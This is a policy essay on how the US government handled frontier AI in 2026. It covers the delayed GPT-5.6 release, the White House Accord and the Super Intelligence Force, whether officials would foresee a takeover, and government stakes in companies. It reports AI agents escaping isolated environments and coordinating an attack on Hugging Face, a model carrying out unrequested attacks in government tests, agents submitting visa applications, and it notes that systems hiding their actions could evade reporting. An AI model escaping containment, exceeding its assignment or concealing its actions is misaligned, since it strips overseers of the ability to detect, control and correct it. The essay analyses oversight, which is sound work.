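On 24 June, before Anthropic's dispute was over, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, which The Information obtained, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* attributes the request to concerns raised by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy.

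OpenAI's public announcement on 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder. It refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials had merely seen a list. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI described sending names to the government and receiving feedback. But they also report that the government had approved the first users. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of first users at around 20 organisations.

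OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and officials do not seem to have cited any law that required it. It is less clear whether the company could have refused. Tom's Hardware cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. The Commerce Department had also just removed a competitor's best models from the market, so Altman had good reason to take a request seriously.

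The government asked for this delay even though OpenAI rated the model below its own highest danger level for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted a limited preview as a short-term step while the government worked out the framework in the June order. But it said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

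The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. By then, the administration was rethinking its hands-off approach because of more powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

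In the last days of June, the newest leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI were available only to customers the government had cleared. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were repurposing existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics worried that the arrangement had no published criteria and no appeal, so officials could favour one company over another and the loser would have no legal remedy. A formal licence would have given the labs more protection.

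### From orders to pledges

On 29 September, after a summer of security incidents involving the labs' own systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. The White House did not issue another order. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits, and says the United States was sticking to self-regulation. The phrase "morally binding" comes from Trump.

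On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

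The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or rules.

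Michael's job is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. The companies have some reason to take this warning seriously even without a new rule, because Ferguson's agency can investigate them and Michael's department buys their models. But the government will still learn mainly what the labs notice and choose to report.

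On 3 December the force met the companies and set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report, gives them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including checks that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
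| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't make the accord enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls it "nonbinding". The companies will also hire their own auditors. Public companies do the same for their accounts, but the law requires those audits, and regulators can punish both the company and the auditor for misleading investors.

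The accord addresses a danger that the June measures mostly ignored. In June officials worried that people would use a model to hack, but the accord's control against unexpected access concerns what a model does by itself, which is much closer to the fear of a system that could seize power. Yet the government has relied on promises to deal with models that act on their own, although it had used a legal order against a possible misuse of Fable 5.

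At the December meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier that its models had found a new attack on encryption standards, so officials had assessed the finding quickly and apparently saw no need for an emergency measure.

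### What the midterms change

The Democrats' victory in November gives them control of the agenda in both houses of Congress from January, but probably not enough votes to pass an AI law the president opposes. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

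Congress already has several proposals to choose from. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends. Congress could also put new testing rules into a defence or spending bill, which the president would find harder to veto.

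The new majority can investigate without the president's signature. Committees could subpoena the legal reasoning behind the Fable directive, ask what officials told OpenAI would happen if it released GPT-5.6 without approval, and check whether the companies have met their deadlines under the accord. Hearings could show which of the administration's requests a company was free to refuse, though they would not stop a training run. They could also help build support for a formal process. Anthropic has already asked for one, so a bill to create it would have the support of at least one large lab.

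### Could a company have refused?

The government clearly acted in 2026, but nearly always after a lab had already built the model in question.

| Measure | When officials acted | Legal force | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request over Mythos | After Anthropic had built the model and restricted it | No specific authority | None |
| June executive order | Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos | Directs agencies; voluntary for labs | None required, though labs may bring in models still in development |
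| Fable 5 directive | Three days after public release | Binding export controls | None known |
| Request over GPT-5.6 | After training, before general release | Voluntary, according to OpenAI | None |
| White House Accord | After the summer's incidents | Voluntary | Depends on controls that the companies run |
| Super Intelligence Force | After the accord | No new rules discussed at its first meeting | None so far |

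The GPT-5.6 request came early enough to keep the model from the general public. That may be enough if the danger is outsiders using the model to hack, since they wouldn't have access to it, but it would be too late if the model were already dangerous inside the company.

Fable 5 is the only case in which a company clearly had to obey. Anthropic objected, could point to weaker models that did the same things, and had the support of many security experts, but it still turned the model off within hours. If the sceptics were right about the government's legal authority, Anthropic might have won in court. But a lawsuit could have taken far longer than the 18 days the controls lasted, and the company would have lost customers every week the model was offline. The government could probably have enforced the controls for long enough to matter, even if it eventually lost the case.

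This also helps explain why OpenAI agreed so readily. Once the government had shown it would use export controls on a model, its requests carried an implicit threat. Herd's two officials need such a threat for their unofficial visit to work, and by late June they would have had one.

But neither company had much reason to resist. OpenAI waited 13 days for a general release that it hoped to make within a couple of weeks anyway, and both labs wanted a good working relationship with their largest potential regulator. Stopping a training run for six months would hurt a lab far more, especially if its competitors kept going. No official is known to have demanded this, so the events of 2026 don't show whether a lab would agree to it. The stricter test is whether the state can stop or redirect training against a company's will, and there is still no example of it doing so.

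### Early state control, or self-regulation with encouragement

An essay in the Cairo Review treats these events as an early stage of state control. It calls Fable 5 possibly the first real test of the new system, because the government interfered with a model that its developer had judged ready for release. It cites reports that, by the summer, several AI executives already believed the government expected early access to advanced models and continuous consultation about major launches, whatever the law required. Talk of public equity stakes in the labs also suggested a move toward state control. On this reading, a licensing system was growing out of individual crises, and the lack of a law made officials more powerful because their authority had no clear legal limits.

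The essay predicted that pressure would build for new authorities after Fable 5, because the dispute had shown that there was no settled way to decide who could release a model. Six months later, this had only partly happened. The administration had created a task force and started work on a reporting system, but then turned to an accord that gave it no new legal power over the companies.

The autumn better fits the other reading, in which the companies regulate themselves and officials encourage them. The labs hire the auditors, run the internal controls, convene the board committees and write some of the standards. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers how much capability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with,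 how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. The scale would be useful to officials, who in June had no agreed standard for when to act, but the government would then be judging companies by a test they had written. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, Fable 5 would have scored low on the first measure, added capability.

The early-control reading is more convincing about releases, because in June the government showed that it could decide who used a finished model, at least for a few weeks. It has shown no comparable power over what labs build or how they use models internally, and the accord leaves both largely to them, so the self-regulation reading is more convincing about training. The labs may be keeping their promises partly because of what the government did in June, in which case the pledges have more force than their wording suggests.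 The first test of that force comes on 31 December, by which time each company should have hired an auditor. If one of them has not and the administration does nothing, the accord will look much more like self-regulation.

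## Whether officials will recognise takeover-capable systems in advance

Officials intervened in June 2026 mainly because they feared that people would use finished models to hack. To stop a system capable of takeover, they might have to foresee the danger before a lab proposes to release the system.

Foresight requires officials to see what an AI system can do, believe that this could lead to an AI takeover, expect it soon, and act on that belief. They can manage one step and fail at the next. For example, a government tester might find that a new model can do most of a lab's research, and her department might welcome this as good for American industry because nobody there connects faster research with losing control of the systems it produces. Officials who do make the connection might not expect the danger until the 2040s, after they have left their jobs. Those who expect it by 2028 might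 still leave the labs alone because they fear China more.

The early atomic programme stalled mostly on timing, but with AI, officials could get stuck at any of the four steps.

### Warnings in official documents

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in its 2024 report (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Well before the events of 2026, then, the commission evidently thought AGI was close enough to be worth a national effort. But its recommendation is about getting AGI before China does, and a government could carry it out in full without asking whether it could control the system.

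A Senate bill addresses the danger of a takeover much more directly. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September that year. It would require the Energy Department to test any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senator Blackburn's draft contains similar language.

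The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. This wording reflects concern about the system itself as well as about foreign rivals. The bill also defines "scheming" as an AI deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

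The bill's definition of loss of control is so broad that it may be hard to use. It includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so an AI office assistant that edited the wrong file might count alongside a system that broke into another company. Officials would still have to work out which reports mattered. Someone would also have to decide when superintelligence "seems likely to arise", and the bill sets no test for this. The nationalisation clause would therefore help only if officials had already recognised the danger.

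*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the bill partly because it would help the government keep up with a fast-changing field. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction. The bill has not become law, and although it shows what two senators were willing to propose, it is little evidence of what the other 98 think.

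Members of the House had heard a similar warning three months earlier. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Defense Department, told a hearing on 25 June 2025 that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, and Beall (2025) described it as "humanity against time and our own creation". He said it got less attention because it was unprecedented. The hearing's opening statement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) was almost entirely about the first race, and included a warning that the Chinese Communist Party would seize another critical technology if the United States failed to act.

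Witnesses from the labs do not always press the point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified at the same hearing, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark said many helpful things but constantly pulled back and emphasised lesser concerns. On 17 October 2026, Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. He wrote in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that he concentrated on how people could share in AI's benefits and planned to say more about the risks later. Officials who hear mainly about jobs and economic growth could be well informed about AI without ever thinking about a takeover.

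Some of the clearest warnings come from people who have left government. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, approached the journalist Ezra Klein for an interview, which became the episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Paul Christiano was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the labs did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, some officials who might have recognised the danger no longer have the authority to act on it.

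### What the administration says

Trump's public statements on AI are almost all about keeping the American lead. In September 2026, Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and CBS News quoted him saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In a post that month, quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry but to "watch over it". According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the labs' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and thought the labs should take responsibility and find solutions themselves.

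Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has a more detailed position. On 30 September he rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would keep developing the technology while the United States held back. He called superintelligence "a national security issue", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar*. The White House had just adopted "superintelligence" as a word for AI in general, so his remark does not show that he expects systems far more capable than people. A few days later the force had a charter to address threats without overregulating.

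After the force's first meeting, Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors the country had to stay ahead of. *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* (Asianet Newsable) reports that he also worried about spies, openly available models that anyone could misuse, and attacks on water, electricity and communications. His concern about espionage had a basis, since the FBI had just charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

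Clayton takes AI systems that act by themselves seriously, but he treats them as a matter of incidents and responsibility. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said on 17 October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. His priority was a process for companies to report incidents quickly, and the force was considering making these reports mandatory. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the force as concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

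The force's committees cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. A separate Justice Department task force deals with foreign actors and fraudsters, according to a sceptical article by Novak. Officials are most likely to consider a takeover in the risk study by the president's science advisers, which will draw on experts including Nobel laureates. But David Sacks, who leads the advisers, described the reaction to AI in June as "almost like a moral panic", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He feared that the country would overreact and hand the technology to China.

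None of this proves that these officials have failed to foresee a takeover. They may believe the warnings but keep quiet because they don't want to frighten investors or strengthen the case for rules they oppose. The administration was also much more cautious over Fable 5 than its September speeches suggest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an official doubts the danger or accepts it but has decided that losing to China would be worse.

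### A rival, an accident or the system itself

What officials fear matters as much as how worried they are, because different fears lead to different policies.

| Main fear | Who has expressed it | Policy it favours | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival gets advanced AI first | The 2024 commission, Trump, Clayton | Speed, secrecy, export controls, perhaps a state project | Faster, unless security comes first |
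| Accidents and misuse | Clayton, Bessent on the labs' responsibility | Incident reports, repairs, liability | Little |
| The system itself takes control | Beall, Hawley and Blumenthal, Christiano | Containment, limits on training, the ability to shut systems down | Slower or stopped |

The state could take over a lab out of fear of a rival without making anyone safer from the lab's systems. Officials might merge research teams and guard the weights to train a more powerful model sooner. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. But they rate the risk of losing control as high under a US national project, the same rating they give to a lightly regulated industry. Herd could therefore be right that the state will want AGI for its power, while the officials who take charge of it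 overlook the danger it poses to them.

Fear of accidents produces rules that work well for ordinary technology. Clayton compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety together. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could fix the fault before many more people died. Liability also requires a court that can collect damages after the harm is done. Neither method works for an event that removes the government's power to investigate or to collect damages.

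Worry about China can also be a reason to slow down. Christiano wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and American labs would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Officials who care only about China could accept this argument. It may persuade them better than a direct warning about AI taking over, because it starts from something they already believe.

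### What officials can see

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public investigation of how much the government knows about what happens inside the labs. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year on it for Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices and joined former special forces operators on an inspection of a working data centre.

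Harris and Harris concluded that the US government did not clearly understand what models trained in the US could do. A former lab researcher told them that officials didn't really know what was going on in the labs and were "not even allowed to talk to people" there. He said the labs tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Unlike Chinese agencies, US agencies also face constitutional limits on spying on American companies. Harris and Harris thought China might at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's most advanced work. Wiblin considers it possible in December 2026 that theft gives China more access to American frontier models than the US government has.

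Some of the information that officials lacked was fairly easy to get. Harris and Harris describe Silicon Valley gossip as a surprisingly reliable guide to the next advance in AI for anyone who knows the right people. In February 2025, insiders at one lab told them that AI already wrote as much as half of the lab's code and that they expected this share to reach 75 percent by the end of the year. An official with good friends at a lab could have learned this much earlier than one who relied on published reports.

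Harris and Harris relied heavily on a network of contacts they had built over four years, so their investigation is not a representative survey. Many of the people they quote are anonymous, and redactions hide some of the evidence. Harris and Harris also argue for much stronger security around the labs, which gave them a reason to emphasise how badly things were going. Surveys of AI researchers are common, but most evidence of officials' beliefs comes from speeches and interviews like these, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of officials expects AGI soon.

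Because of government testing, officials can now see more than they could in early 2025, at least of models nearly ready for release. The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release and with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A government would need this sort of evidence to recognise a system that goes beyond its orders, but the tests don't establish how the model would behave outside a simulation or whether such behaviour could grow into a takeover.

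Unreleased models are harder to assess. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web. Anyone could read the papers, but that is a poor substitute for testing the model. The Biden administration's reporting rule would have helped a little, because it required companies to tell the government when they planned a training run above 10^26 operations. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it did not require companies to run any particular test or to report that a particular dangerous ability had appeared. Officials could have known about a large training run and still been surprised by what the resulting model could do.

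Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. It said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, just over a year after the set was released, according to QbitAI. Once models reach the top of a test, officials can no longer use it to tell a small advance from a large one, just as the difference starts to matter most.

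### How long the news takes to reach a government

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, shows how long a government can wait to learn what an AI system has done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Officials could learn of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement, but for the next four days nobody could have told them for certain whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI did not yet know.

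More than 1,000 agents had escaped environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, and some had divided up the work and shared information, according to KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). There was no full account until METR published its investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal took much longer to be discovered and reported. It happened in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach.

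Clayton's reporting process could shorten the second delay but would do little about the first, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The visa case also involved a delay. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications through the State Department's website between May and August, so the first was on the government's own system months before the case became public in the autumn. To speed up detection, officials would need rules on how closely labs monitor their agents, and probably better monitoring of government websites.

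The government addressed a similar problem in 1959 by setting up CRITIC, a system for carrying urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified review that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the average time for a message to reach the White House fell within a year from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests a similar channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities within a government-run project. A version for private labs would need a legal duty to report and a list of what counts as urgent, and it would still depend on someone at the lab raising the alarm.

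These incidents may also give officials too much confidence. People discovered them because the systems left traces on other organisations' computers. A system better at hiding its actions might leave nothing to report, so regular incident reports could lead officials to think they were seeing most incidents when they were seeing only the less well hidden ones.

### Warning or habit

People who expect a slow takeoff often assume it will give governments time to learn. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Clark told NPR that evidence of AI systems deceiving people or escaping from test environments had been academic in earlier years, but that in 2026 "we've seen these things occur in the wild." He called the incidents warning shots that gave the country a window to act. In September, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same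 event to urge Congress to move faster. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" might win veto-proof majorities in Congress, and he expects more measures to join them as concern grows.

But gradual progress can also make each new capability seem ordinary. If officials handled the last incident with a phone call and a software fix, they will probably expect to handle the next one the same way. Each model is only somewhat better than the one before it, so there may be no release that forces officials to admit the situation has changed.

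Some lawmakers may also come to believe that nobody can stop AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described AI development as unavoidable and so argued that limits were neither possible nor desirable. An executive from Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, used the same image. A senator who thinks this way could take each year's improvement in AI as further proof that nothing can be done.

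Expert forecasts vary enough that officials can choose a date that suits them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median AI researcher in a 2022 survey expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the median was 2047, and answers changed a lot with the wording of the question. In 2025 a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at only 30 percent. By September 2026 OpenAI was already claiming a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems.

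People who follow the field full time also disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave their odds, as of November 2026, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo said above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap mattered less than it seemed, because even the lower figure called for a serious plan. Most governments would prepare for a 20 percent chance of war within about two years. An official who wants to wait can still cite Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation.

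Officials may also remember that the government has backed this kind of project too early. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at something like AGI long before anyone knew how to build it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) uses this example in examining how states could tell that AGI was within reach.

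Levin and Maas expected a government's view to change suddenly. While the basic science is missing, extra money achieves little. Once researchers have broken the problem into parts that many teams can work on at the same time, a period Levin and Maas call the runway, a huge budget can bring the result forward by years. In their account, states keep asking whether any amount of money would let them sprint to AGI, and concluding that it would not. Once a state concludes that it would, its interest in cooperation and openness could collapse very quickly.

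Levin and Maas used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to estimate that a sprint to build AGI would cost roughly $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond the private sector. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and a large part of it was for AI. This private spending may have removed the moment when Levin and Maas expected officials to recognise that AGI was close. A president who had to ask Congress for $80 billion would have needed to explain why AGI was close, and Congress would have questioned the experts. Because companies are paying, no budget request has forced officials to decide whether they believe AGI is close.

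So far, officials have learned from gradual AI progress to treat hacking as a danger and respond to it within days, but that progress has had much less visible effect on whether they believe a system could take over. Hacking repeatedly causes damage that officials can inspect, whereas no smaller event is clearly the same kind of thing as a takeover. The Hugging Face attack came fairly close, since the agents escaped and worked together, but Washington responded mainly with audits, internal controls and plans for faster reporting.

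Recognition is therefore more likely to come suddenly than gradually, perhaps after a worse incident or a specific estimate from people the president trusts. Harris and Harris also expected that if the United States ever launched a national project, it would recognise the need abruptly and then wish it had spent more time preparing. Many of the security measures they recommend take months or years to put in place. A government convinced overnight could send people to a lab the next day, but it would still have to wait for secure data centres and for staff who knew what to look for.

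## Funding, part-ownership or nationalisation under a free-market administration

People often predict that a government that favours free markets will support AI labs with money, contracts, electricity and permits, and leave ownership to investors. Donald Trump's second administration is a good test of this, because it opposes most AI regulation and many of its supporters believe in free markets. So far the government owns no shares in frontier labs, as predicted, but the administration has agreed to take stakes in dozens of other companies.

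### Intel and U.S. Steel

The largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, according to Trump's account in CBS News, he suggested that Intel give the government 10 percent of the company, and Tan agreed.

The government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a total of $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company. According to Intel, $5.7 billion of this was grant money awarded under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. Intel was already set to receive this money, so the government got its shares mostly by changing the terms of existing support.

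The shares carry votes, but the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information. For five years it can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its business of making chips for other companies falls below 51 percent. Only this last term puts much pressure on Intel's strategy.

Under the deal, the government also gave up the rights to reclaim money and share in profits that came with $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid Intel. About a third of the new shares sat in escrow until Intel met milestones in the Pentagon programme, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. The stake has done very well as an investment. Its value rose as high as $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to roughly $41 billion, according to a Wall Street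 Journal article carried by Mint.

U.S. Steel is almost the reverse case, because the government got control without a financial stake, as the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* points out. In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion, on condition that the government received a golden share. The share confers no economic benefit and can't be sold, according to a memo from the law firm Cravath. But it lets the president appoint a director and veto certain decisions. These include closing plants, moving jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and buying American competitors, according to an Associated Press report carried by PublicSource. The company's filings name Trump as the person whose consent it needs while he is president. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

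In 2025 the Trump administration used the golden share to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois, according to *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026). That November, Trump put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board and chose an under secretary to exercise the vetoes (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025).

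The government got shares from Intel and control from Nippon Steel, probably because Intel needed money while Nippon Steel needed permission.

### Why nobody agrees on the number of stakes

The government has no central list of its holdings, which are spread over at least four agencies, so outsiders must count them from announcements. Cato, a free-market think tank, had counted 41 companies by early December 2026. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals, including some that gave the government only warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. One company can sign several deals, and one deal can involve more than one agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed 30 deals in July, although its figures for each agency add up to 32.

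The definition of a deal also varies between counts. The Commerce Department announced nine quantum-computing agreements in a single week, which Roytburg describes as closer to term sheets than signed contracts. Zeballos-Roig's *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock* gives a total of 49 but no counting method. Counts also go out of date quickly. Cato's tally was 31 deals in August.

The government's stakes have cost around $30 billion in total, according to a February report, and nearly a third of that was for Intel. In December, CBS News had put the total at about $10 billion.

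From the 1950s until recently, the US government typically owned shares in companies only as part of temporary rescues, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The Trump administration's new stakes are mostly a response to China. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes them as proactive investments meant to protect American supplies of chips, minerals and nuclear energy. Trump made these investments despite free-market principles, and some Republicans now want to write the practice into law, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026).

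### What people have proposed for AI companies

Sam Altman reportedly suggested a public stake in AI companies to Trump in 2025, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces.

The idea attracted much more attention in the first week of June. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns as direct payments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as quoted in *MAGA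 hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also said that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics, according to a Reuters columnist.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5 percent of the company. Altman and his colleagues suggested that every leading American AI company put 5 percent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage and that a deal might require an act of Congress. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* notes that OpenAI proposed this deal, whereas the government initiated the one with Intel. No other lab is known to have agreed to take part.

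In November, Trump talked about a government stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI. On the 23rd he told CNBC that he would have loved one but did not want to get sued, apparently because he owns Nvidia shares. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint. International Business Times UK reported in *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus* that by 1 December he had discussed the idea with officials but had not approached the company.

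The table separates what companies have agreed to from what people have only discussed.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 percent, with votes that mostly follow the board | Agreed in August 2025 |
| U.S. Steel | Vetoes and one director, no income | In force since June 2025 |
| Trump's AI partnership | Unspecified stakes in leading labs | Remarks and talks, no agreement |
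| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent of each leading AI company, held in a public fund | Early talks, no published terms |
| Sanders's plan | 50 percent of the largest AI companies, with votes and board seats | A proposal, not law |
| Nvidia | Unspecified stake | Discussed inside the White House only |

The government would find it much harder to buy a stake in Nvidia than in Intel, because Nvidia has no unpaid CHIPS Act grants to convert into shares. Nvidia's share price rose 31.5 percent on the day its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, adding about $1 trillion to the company's value, which implies a total of a little over $4 trillion. A 10 percent stake would therefore cost more than $400 billion, over 45 times what the government committed to Intel. Unless Congress provided that money, Nvidia would have to give the shares away or trade them for something it wanted.

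### What 5 percent would be worth

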